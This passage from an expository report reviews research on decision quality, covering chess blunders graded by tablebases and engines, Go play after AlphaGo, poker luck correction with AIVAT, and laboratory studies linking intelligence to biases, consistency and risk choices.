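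Anderson and colleagues used about 200 million games that amateurs had played on an internet chess server and about one million from international tournaments. They selected the positions with six pieces or fewer, then dropped those in which the player to move was already losing, because no move could make the result worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. They defined a *blunder* as a move that worsens the result the player can force, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delays a win does not count as a blunder.

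They measured the danger of a position by its *blunder potential*, the fraction of legal moves that are blunders. In the position below, White has a king (K) and a pawn (P), Black has only a king (k), and it is Black's turn.

```
8   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
7   .   .   .   .   k   .   .   .
6   .   .   .   .   P   .   .   .
5   .   .   .   .   K   .   .   .
    a   b   c   d   e   f   g   h
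```

White wins if the pawn safely reaches the top row and becomes a queen. Black has three legal moves, all with the king, to d8, e8 or f8. Moving straight back to e8 draws, because Black can then step opposite the white king each time it approaches. If Black moves to d8, White's king moves to d6 and Black can no longer stop the pawn. Moving to f8 loses in the same way. Two of the three legal moves are blunders, so the blunder potential is 2/3.

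Someone who moved at random would blunder here 67% of the time. Real players do much better, and Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model roughly fits their error rates. In the model, an amateur is 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and a top player 100 times as likely. For a position like this one, it predicts a blunder rate of 2/(15 + 2), or 12%, for amateurs and 2/(100 + 2), or 2%, for top players. Actual rates may be lower, because blunder potential doesn't measure how easy the right move is to see, and this ending is a standard lesson for beginners.

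### Danger and skill

Blunders became steadily rarer as ratings rose, though the improvement levelled off among the strongest players. The danger of the position, measured by its blunder potential, made a bigger difference. Even amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often at a given blunder potential than those rated 1800 did when it was 0.2 higher. Yet a player rated 600 Elo points higher should score about 97% against the weaker player. The pattern was similar among top players, and those rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

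Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a move would be a blunder. Half the moves in the sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time using facts about the position, and adding the two players' ratings did not help. Using only the ratings, it was right 55% of the time. When the researchers looked at one exact position at a time, predictions from the player's rating alone were right 62% of the time.

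Skill may still matter a good deal, because these figures depend on how much the positions vary. If all the positions were equally dangerous, skill would account for more of the variation in blunders. Small differences per move also add up. Suppose one player blunders in 5% of critical positions and another in 10%. An observer who saw one move by each could hardly tell them apart, but over 20 such positions the first has a 36% chance of making no blunder and the second has a 12% chance.

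Some positions occurred thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different ratings in the same position. In some of the most common ones, stronger players made fewer errors, as expected. In several others, the error rate was about the same at every rating, and in several more, stronger players made more errors than weaker ones.

The stronger players do not seem to have blundered on purpose to set a trap. In each example of this kind, the player to move could force a win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win brought no later advantage. Experienced players may have learnt a rule of thumb that works in most similar positions but fails in these. The records can't confirm this, because they contain only the moves and not the reasons for them. In many of the amateur games, each player also had just three minutes, which left little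 time to question a habit. Still, the finding counts against the simplest form of the claim, that a more able person chooses better in every situation, even though higher-rated players make fewer errors across the usual mix of positions.

### Why slower moves were worse

In the three-minute games, amateurs blundered much more often once they had less than about ten seconds left. Above that, extra time made little difference. But moves that players spent longer on were worse than those they played quickly. This held when Anderson and colleagues compared moves with similar time left, similar blunder potential, or the same position.

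The likely reason is that people think longer when they don't know what to do. Suppose a player recognises half of the positions she meets, and in those she moves at once and errs 2% of the time. She doesn't recognise the other half, where she would err 30% of the time if she guessed, but thinking reduces this to 15%. Her slow moves are then more than seven times as likely to be errors as her quick ones, even though thinking halved her error rate in the unfamiliar positions. Comparing moves in the same position doesn't solve the problem, because a position that one player knows well may be unfamiliar to another.

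Researchers have to control the amount of thinking to measure the effect of thinking itself. Cauwet and colleagues did this with their Chinese Dark Chess program, which scored better against the same opponent when it ran more simulations.

### Grading moves with an engine

Most chess positions have too many pieces for any tablebase, so researchers grade moves with an engine instead. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, describe how this works:

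1. The engine builds a tree of possible moves and replies down to a fixed depth, which was 21 moves in their study.
2. It gives a score to each position at the end of the tree, based on the remaining pieces, their freedom to move, the arrangement of the pawns and the safety of the kings. The unit is the advantage of one extra pawn.
3. It works back up the tree, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself.

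In one example, White would be ahead by 0.95 pawns if Black moved a knight to b4, the engine's choice. Black captured on b2 with the queen instead, and White's lead became 1.14 pawns. Black's move was therefore worse than the engine's choice by 1.14 − 0.95 = 0.19 pawns.

This number is an estimate of regret. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) points out that a perfect evaluator would give only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss, so Black's capture either changed the result under best play or made no difference. The engine gives fractions because it can't search to the end of the game, and Chacoma and Billoni suggest reading them as something like a probability of winning.

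Researchers can count how often a player finds the engine's best move, or they can add up how much value the player's moves lose, measured in pawns. In one position that Chacoma and Billoni describe, the three best moves are worth 0.37, 0.37 and 0.35 pawns. In another, the best move attacks the king and queen at once and is worth 2.96, while the second-best is worth −4.11. Missing the best move matters little in the first position and probably loses the game in the second, but a simple count scores both misses the same. Both beginners and elite players found the best move more often when it was much better than the alternatives.

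In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) used an engine to study how speed related to quality in 80,359 moves by professionals who had at least two hours each per game. They excluded each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart. Comparing moves by the same player in the same game, they found that players were 2.3 percentage points less likely to play the engine's best move for each extra minute they spent thinking. The difference was still 1.6 points after they adjusted for the time left, the complexity of the position and the gap between the two best moves.

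Among moves that took equally long, players were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to find the best move when they had an extra hour left on the clock. Sunde and colleagues consider this consistent with less time pressure leading to better decisions. Before they accounted for how long each move took, having more time left also seemed to go with worse moves.

They explain the results with a model in which a player collects noisy impressions of each move until one seems clearly better. If the impressions are strong, she decides early and is usually right, so a long think suggests that they were weak. The model fits the data, but it doesn't imply that she would have played better by hurrying. The players chose when to think longer, and the controls for complexity measured how hard a position was for the engine, which may differ from how hard it was for the player.

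### When the engine's choice is not the best one

An engine can also be wrong. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) used engines to grade games between other engines. It measured errors in expected game points, because losing a pawn matters much less in a winning position than in an even one. The best version of Stockfish had an average loss of −0.29 points a game, which means that it played better than the engine grading it. This is a smaller problem when an engine grades people. The version of Stockfish that Sunde and colleagues used had an estimated rating of 3544, while the world champion at the time, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2856. Engines' evaluations can also contradict one another, which the section on AI systems covers.

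A more basic limit is that an engine rates moves as if the opponent will reply as well as the engine would. Suppose a player can choose between a quiet move that guarantees a draw and a trap that loses if the opponent finds one obscure reply but wins otherwise. The engine finds the reply and marks the trap as a serious error. If a human opponent would miss it 80% of the time, the trap has an expected score of 0.8 and the quiet move only 0.5, so the trap is the better choice. Tablebases have the same limit. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats two drawing moves as equal even if one gives the opponent far more chances to go wrong.

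Ismail tried to allow for this with a score that combines a player's accuracy with the results of the games. In elite games, Carlsen lost 0.66 points a game by the engine's estimate and Bobby Fischer lost 0.75, but each scored 157 on the combined measure. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents. But those opponents may have erred more anyway, since they played decades before Carlsen's and had no strong engines to prepare with.

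In a study of 106,391 moves, Zegners and colleagues compared professionals with an engine weakened to a similar strength, and used the full engine to grade both. Compared with players in even positions, players who were ahead by more than half a pawn were 8 percentage points more likely to choose a worse move than the weakened engine did. The researchers suggest that players with a lead may prefer simpler, less risky moves. If so, some of the moves graded as errors were sensible for a player who might make a mistake in a complicated position.

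Players who were behind by more than half a pawn were 3 percentage points more likely than players in even positions to choose a better move than the weakened engine did. But when Zegners and colleagues measured how much better or worse the moves were, in pawns, the players who were behind did slightly worse overall. So whether players choose better when they are losing depends on whether researchers count the better moves or add up the differences in value.

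### Intelligence among chess players

A rating measures success at chess, so the fact that higher-rated players make fewer errors doesn't yet show that intelligence helps. Both players see the whole board, and a stronger player may reason better or may simply know more about chess. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined the results of earlier studies that had measured chess skill and cognitive ability separately. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with mental speed and 0.22 with general knowledge and vocabulary. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.)

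These correlations are modest. If cognitive ability and chess skill both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that the abler of two players is also the better chess player about 58% of the time. Burgoyne and colleagues found that chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or visual and spatial ability (0.13), which many people would have expected to matter most.

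Among players with official rankings, the correlation was only 0.14, perhaps partly because few people with low ability reach that level. ACSH's *Chess Success*, a news article about the research, quotes the team describing strong players as a "winnowed" group who "all tend to be fairly bright". Intelligence may then explain little of the difference in their play, even if they all needed it to reach that level.

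The correlations also don't establish the cause. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes another meta-analysis, in which chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on several cognitive skills. That would put the average player above roughly 69% of non-players. Chess might train these skills, or people who already have them might be more likely to take up the game and keep playing. Cleverer children may also practise more because they win more often, in which case intelligence would improve their moves partly through practice.

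### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, and other superhuman programs followed within two years. Professionals could now study stronger moves than any that people had played, and they learned more about which moves work. Their information about the position didn't change, since they could always see the whole board.

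Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They had the superhuman program KataGo choose a move in each position, then estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. The human move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the score would be 97.

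The average quality of moves changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to make the sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their records. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than comparable familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves 0.09 points worse on average. The programs thus seem to have reduced how much quality players lost by trying something new.

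Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an opponent who hadn't improved.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer followed any earlier sequence. Players also chose better moves right after an opponent had departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. When Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

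These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, also found that players seemed to improve by observing the programs' reasoning. But no group of professionals lacked access to the programs, so the timing is the main evidence that the programs caused the change. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty led to the better moves. KataGo also belongs to the same generation of programs that players were learning from, so if players picked up its general style, their scores would rise even where that style was no improvement. This probably explains only part of the gain, since the programs beat everyone who plays in the older style. Professionals' ratings and results against each other couldn't show an improvement that they all shared.

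### How many games it takes to see a difference

Where no tablebase or engine can grade the choices, researchers have to rely on results, which contain a lot of luck. Suppose a player wins 55% of her games in the long run, in a game without draws, and a researcher wants to distinguish her from someone who wins 50%. Over n games, the usual 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98/√n

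For the margin to be no more than 0.05, n must be at least (0.98/0.05)² ≈ 384.2, so the researcher needs 385 games. With that many games, the player still has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because she will win less than 55% of them about half the time. The researcher needs about 780 games for an 80% chance of detecting her advantage. To distinguish a player who wins 52% of her games from one who wins 50%, the researcher needs about 2,400 games just to bring the margin down to two percentage points.

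It takes a very large number of hands to tell which poker player is better, because the amounts won and lost vary so much from hand to hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, one of the best programs at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulated matches, results had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. With that much variation, the margin of error after 80,000 hands would be about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, as large as the professionals' lead.

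### Removing luck from poker results

Burch and colleagues developed a method called AIVAT to get more out of the same hands. Its simplest part corrects for the cards. Before looking at the results, a researcher estimates how much each deal is worth to a player on average, then subtracts the part of the result that came from a better or worse deal than usual. Suppose that good and bad cards are equally likely, and that the researcher values good cards at +20 chips and bad cards at −20:

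| | Result in chips | Estimated luck | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cards | +30 | +20 | +10 |
| Bad cards | −12 | −20 | +8 |
| Average | +9 | 0 | +9 |

The average stays the same, but the two results are 2 chips apart instead of 42. The estimates don't have to be accurate. If the researcher had valued the cards at +5 and −5, the corrected results would be +25 and −7, which still average +9. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't favour either player, because the corrections average zero across all possible deals. A player therefore can't raise her expected score by changing her play to suit the method.

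AIVAT also corrects for luck in a player's own choices. Good poker players vary their actions at random so that opponents can't read them, and any single choice may turn out well or badly by chance. If the researcher knows the probabilities with which a program chooses, AIVAT can correct for this luck as it does for the luck of the deal. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way if they had been different, so the method can also average over all the hands the program might have held. Both steps require knowing the player's strategy, which researchers usually do for a program but not for a person.

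In one million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em, the full method cut the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. The effect was larger in *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, where 5,000 hands corrected with a version of the method gave about the same precision as 150,000 uncorrected ones.

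Correcting for luck can also reverse the apparent result. The poker program Pluribus lost chips overall against five human professionals at a time, but Kim and Sandholm (2026) recall in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the same hands showed it to be superhuman after this correction. A corrected total measures how much a player can expect to win against those particular opponents. It doesn't show which of the player's decisions were good, so it can't replace the move-by-move grades researchers use in chess and Go.

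The method is fair only if researchers fix their estimates before they see the hands. To demonstrate this, Kim and Sandholm deliberately fitted the estimates to the records of the Pluribus matches. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players consider a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate, and the players can't all win a zero-sum game. With other estimates, Kim and Sandholm found overwhelming statistical significance both that Pluribus had won and that it had lost. They add that the original finding about Pluribus was correct.

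## Laboratory experiments on reasoning and choice

Laboratory researchers can avoid much of the difficulty of separating luck from skill that arises in studies of poker, because they write the questions, set the odds and give the same choice to thousands of people. They still need a standard for judging which choices are better. Some compare each answer with a rule of logic or probability. Others check only whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, without judging what the person wants.

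### Choosing by the odds

Suppose a computer hides a token at random behind one of ten boxes, seven red and three blue, and a person guesses the colour of that box. Always guessing red is right 70% of the time. Over many rounds, some people instead guess red about 70% of the time and blue the other 30%, which psychologists call *probability matching*. They are right in only about 58% of rounds (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If a person would rather be right than wrong, the experimenter can work out the better choice from the odds alone.

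*The role of intelligence in decision‐making in early adolescence* (Flouri, Moulton and Ploubidis, 2018) used a task of this kind with 12,514 British eleven-year-olds, who also bet points on each guess. Children with higher IQs chose the more likely colour more often, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 depending on the child's sex and age at the IQ test. At a correlation of 0.21, the child with the higher IQ would choose that colour more often in about 57% of pairs. Children with higher IQs also matched their bets more closely to the odds, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.22. The links remained after the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, behavioural problems and the mother's education.

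Earlier studies of children gave inconsistent results. Flouri and colleagues suspect this is because most of them used a game in which players have to learn the odds as they play, so a low score could come from slow learning or from poor choices. A test of whether intelligence leads to better choices has to give everyone the same information, and showing all the players the odds does this.

### Choices that agree with one another

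How much risk a person should take depends on what she wants as well as the odds, so economists often judge such choices by their consistency. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the subjects divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between points in the two accounts changed from round to round.

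Suppose that in one round a woman can have 100 points in account A, 50 in account B, or any mix on the straight line between. She takes 20 in A and 40 in B. In another round the limits are reversed, to 50 in A or 100 in B, and she takes 40 in A and 20 in B. In the first round she passed up 40 in A and 30 in B, which is her second choice with 10 more points in B. In the second round she passed up 20 in A and 60 in B, which is her first choice with 20 more points in B. If she prefers more points to fewer, no fixed ranking of the mixes can explain both choices.

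Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices is free of such contradictions exactly when the choices all maximise some fixed utility function that favours having more. Since a single contradiction is enough to fail this test, Choi and colleagues used an index from 0 to 1 that measures how far the person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. In the example, each rejected mix would have cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8, as if the woman had wasted up to a fifth of her points.

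Choi and colleagues call this consistency "decision-making quality", but it is a weaker standard than the one in this report. Someone who puts everything in account A in every round gets a perfect score, even if B would have paid twice as much with the same probability in some rounds. The researchers note that people can be consistent by following a simple rule that doesn't reflect what they really want.

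People with higher incomes or more education were more consistent, and the young were more consistent than the old. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19% more wealth. Adding further controls changed this estimate little. The researchers take this as evidence that a general ability to make decisions affects how much wealth people accumulate over a lifetime. That may be right, but wealth could also improve consistency, because people with savings get more practice at dividing money between accounts.

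### Which biases are related to intelligence

Psychologists have documented dozens of *biases*, systematic departures from some rule of good reasoning. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many of the best-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. They include these:

- In the *conjunction effect*, people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.
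- *Framing effects* occur when people choose differently because someone has described the same results as gains or as losses.
- *Anchoring* pulls people's estimates towards a number that has no bearing on the question.
- People with *omission bias* prefer a harm that comes from doing nothing to a smaller harm that comes from acting.
- The *sunk-cost effect* is the tendency to continue with something because of what it has already cost.

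A further experiment by Stanovich and West found that people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to some other biases: probability matching, *denominator neglect* and *belief bias*. In denominator neglect, a person prefers a bowl with 8 winning tickets among 100 to one with 1 among 10 because 8 is more than 1. Belief bias is the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. For example, "All birds lay eggs, penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds" has a true conclusion, but the same reasoning would imply that crocodiles are birds.

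The design of the experiments probably explains part of the difference. In *What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Stanovich's group says that many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in *between-subjects* designs, where each person sees only one version of a problem. In a framing experiment, for example, one group reads how many patients a treatment will save and another reads how many will die. Nobody sees both descriptions, so even a clever subject has no contradiction to notice. But someone choosing between the two bowls of tickets sees all the information needed to find the mistake. Intelligence may help people correct an error once something makes them suspect one, without making them more likely to suspect one in the first place.

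The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that scores on this test predicted performance on a wide range of bias tasks better than measures of cognitive ability did. The comparison favours the test somewhat, because its questions are much like the bias tasks.

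In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (2016), Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues gave seven such tasks to 250 people and separated reasoning ability from the habit of checking. People who reasoned better tended to perform better, as did those who were less confident in their answers and those who wanted to be surer before acting on them.

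Low correlations can also come from poor measurement. *Overemphasized "g"* argues that researchers should establish that their measures of bias are reliable before concluding that rationality is separate from intelligence. The observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation between ability and a bias is 0.4, and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the ability test and 0.3 for a single question about the bias, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* adds that different problems meant to measure the same bias are not interchangeable, since some depend much more on reflection than others. Many samples also consisted of university students, whose abilities vary less than the public's, which lowers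 correlations further.

Tests of intelligence and rationality overlap. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that scores on the two correlate positively, and that most rationality questions are new to the people who answer them. Psychologists define fluid intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so some of the correlation may mean only that people who do well on one reasoning test do well on another.

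### Decision-making competence

Single questions are unreliable, so psychologists have combined many into longer tests. The best known is the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, tried out on people from diverse backgrounds. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults*, describe its six parts:

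| Part | What people do | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Rate the same options described as gains and as losses | Similar ratings both times |
| Risk perception | Estimate the chance of related events, such as moving to another province within one year and within five | No contradictions, such as a higher chance for one year than for five |
| Sunk costs | Say whether they would finish a dessert they have ordered but no longer want | Stopping |
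| Decision rules | Choose a television set by a stated rule | Picking the set that fits the rule |
| Confidence | Answer true-or-false questions and say how sure they are | Average confidence close to the share of right answers |
| Social norms | Estimate how many people think it is sometimes acceptable to steal, and similar things | Ranking the acts as people's own answers do |

The battery uses both standards. The parts on framing and risk perception test whether a person's answers are consistent, while the parts on decision rules, confidence and social norms compare them with a correct answer. A high score doesn't always mean that someone knows more. On the confidence part, a person who guesses every answer, says she is 50% sure and gets half of them right earns full marks, while a person who says he is certain every time and gets 90% right scores lower, even though he knows more.

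Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that scores on the battery were significantly related to cognitive ability and socioeconomic status, and that people performed fairly consistently across the tasks. Among 339 Chinese adults, Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between resisting framing effects and applying decision rules. But resisting framing effects was not positively linked to resisting sunk costs in their model, so someone can be good at one part of decision-making competence and ordinary at another.

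The battery seems to measure more than intelligence. In 2005, Parker and Fischhoff used an earlier version designed for young people and found that those with higher scores took fewer harmful risks. The link remained after adjustment for two measures of cognitive ability. In a later review, *Decision-Making Competence* (2020), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff suggest that the tasks may also draw on motivation, experience and control of emotions.

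To find out whether high scorers choose better outside the laboratory, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues wrote the Decision Outcomes Inventory. People report which of 41 bad outcomes they have experienced, from throwing away spoiled food to divorce and bankruptcy. Rarer outcomes get more weight. Each outcome's weight is the proportion of people who have not experienced it, among those who could have. For example, if 80% of people who have shopped for food have thrown some away, that outcome has a weight of 0.2. People with higher scores on the battery reported fewer bad outcomes.

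The inventory counts a divorce as a bad outcome whatever the reason for it, though leaving a violent marriage may be the best decision a person ever makes. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* (Geisler and Allwood, 2015) compared inventory scores with 175 Swedes' own views of their lives. Those who had avoided more of the bad outcomes reported fewer daily hassles, such as money worries and lack of time, with a correlation of −0.31. Older people did better on both measures, and holding age constant reduces the correlation to about −0.24. The correlation with life satisfaction was only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Avoiding the listed outcomes seems to make daily life easier, but the study gives little evidence that it makes people more satisfied.

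### Mistakes that look like preferences

In several experiments around 2010, subjects with lower test scores chose safe gambles more often, and many economists concluded that less able people were more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argued in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* that random mistakes could produce the same pattern without any difference in preferences.

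They asked a large sample of Danish adults to choose repeatedly between a safe gamble and a risky one, each settled by the toss of a coin. In the first experiment, the safe gamble always paid 30 or 50 kroner. In the second, it paid 25 or 45. The risky gamble paid 5 kroner or a larger amount that rose from row to row:

| Row | Larger prize, first list | Larger prize, second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
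| 2 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 65 |
| 6 | 110 | 70 |
| 7 | 120 | 75 |
| 8 | 140 | 95 |
| 9 | 170 | 135 |
| 10 | 220 | 215 |

Suppose Ann and Beth are both slightly averse to risk, at about the average level the researchers estimated. Ann makes no mistakes, so she takes the safe gamble in the first three rows of the first list and the first six rows of the second, and the risky gamble in the remaining rows of each. Beth has the same preferences but picks at random in one row out of five, on average.

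Someone who chose at random would average five safe choices on either list, so Beth's lapses move her average towards five. On the first list she averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 safe choices, and on the second 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. An economist who counts safe choices would conclude from the first list that Beth is more cautious than Ann, and from the second that she is less cautious.

In a 2013 working paper, Andersson and colleagues report that the correlation between cognitive ability and the number of safe choices was −0.07 on the first list (1,756 people) and +0.11 on the second (1,142 people). Both correlations are small but statistically significant. The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who took part in both experiments and switched at least once in each, so a difference between the samples can't explain the reversal. In a model that estimated preferences and random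 errors separately, people with higher cognitive ability made fewer errors, but ability was not significantly related to their taste for risk.

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.02, so there is no good evidence of a general link. But the results varied widely between studies, and much of the variation depended on the design of the lists of choices. The average correlation was −0.10 in lists where random choices would make a person look cautious, and 0.02 in balanced lists.

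Lists on which random choices would make a person look reckless should have produced a clearly positive correlation, but the average was only 0.01. The simple averages therefore support only half of the prediction. A regression by Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues agrees more strongly with the prediction, but they define its key variable in two opposite ways. Their meta-analysis also inferred errors from the pattern of correlations instead of counting them. One study they cite did count one kind of error, switching back and forth on a list where a single switch makes sense. Among 672 students in Zurich, 5.7% did this, and this switching correlated at −0.21 with scores on a reasoning test.

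The evidence on attitudes to risk suggests that intelligence affects how reliably people act on their preferences more than it affects the preferences themselves. People who score lower on cognitive tests, for example, are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, persuading them to invest would push them towards something they don't want. Andersson and colleagues suggest that if they avoid shares by mistake, clearer products or financial education might make them better off by their own standards.

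### When ability and information did not help

The experiments described so far gave people little reason to want a particular answer, but political questions often do. Stanovich's group looked for *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, in a very large sample of American university students. Those who had voted for George W. Bush, for example, were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that the invasion of Iraq had made the country safer from terrorists. The researchers found the bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller among the more able students than among the less able on any of them.

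Dan Kahan and colleagues found something more troubling in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave about 1,100 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table was about a skin cream, with numbers something like these:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 225 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 85 | 15 |

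Of the people in the table who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 85% of those who didn't. The cream can still seem to work, because the largest number is in the top left corner. Subjects who were better with numbers were more likely to notice that the improvement rate was lower with the cream. In another version, the same kind of table was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. Here the subjects who were better with numbers were much more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives disagreed most about the table when they were good with numbers.

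Subjects were asked only what the numbers in the table showed, so reasonable distrust of a single study that contradicts everything else they had read would not justify a wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues argue that reading evidence as her friends do may still serve a subject quite well, because her opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on the laws, while disagreeing with her friends may harm her a great deal. Attempts to replicate the well-known finding that this political bias grows with numeracy have had mixed results, and a preregistered replication that Emil Persson and colleagues published in 2021 did not confirm it. It is safer to conclude that ability often fails to protect people from this bias than that it makes the bias worse.

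Useful information can also make people's choices worse. In *How causal information affects decisions* (2020), Min Zheng and colleagues gave people diagrams of what causes what and asked them to choose the best action for a goal such as avoiding weight gain. The diagrams helped in unfamiliar situations, but in familiar ones, people who already had beliefs about the problem chose worse with a diagram than without one. On questions about managing type 2 diabetes, the diagram improved the choices of people who did not have the disease and worsened the choices of those who did.

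Good's theorem applies only to agents who respond correctly to new information, and these subjects apparently didn't. But the experimenters counted the action the diagram supported as correct. A patient who has managed diabetes for ten years may know that this action is wrong for her, and then her "error" would be a sensible use of information the experimenters didn't have.

### Whose standard?

In most of this research, a subject who breaks an experimenter's rule may have made a mistake, or she may not accept the rule. For example, many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, many of the same people choose the 20% chance of $45. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-four chance of getting to play it (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20). But someone who makes both choices could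 reply that she values certainty in itself.

One way to judge a disputed rule is to check whether people follow it more often when they understand it better. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, take this principle from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. They examined whether abler and more reflective people are more likely to follow the usual rules, and they also showed subjects arguments for and against the recommended choice. The principle gives some support to rules such as always guessing the more likely colour, but none to the rules behind biases that are unrelated to ability, such as the preference for certainty in the 2008 paper. Intelligent people may not notice that they are breaking that rule, or they may see nothing wrong with breaking it.

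Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this more directly in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked subjects which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answers. The subjects then chose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with a rule the subject had endorsed, the researchers pointed this out and let the subject change the choice, give up the rule or keep both. Many subjects had endorsed the standard rules, and they often revised their choices to fit when they saw a conflict.

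These people's original choices were mistakes by their own standards, so the objection fails for them. It still holds for anyone who rejected a rule, or who kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. Some subjects may also have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. A revision shows only that a person wants to be consistent, not which of her choices was worse. For example, a woman who took the sure $30 and the 20% chance of $45 can obey the rule by changing either choice.

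### Correlation and cause

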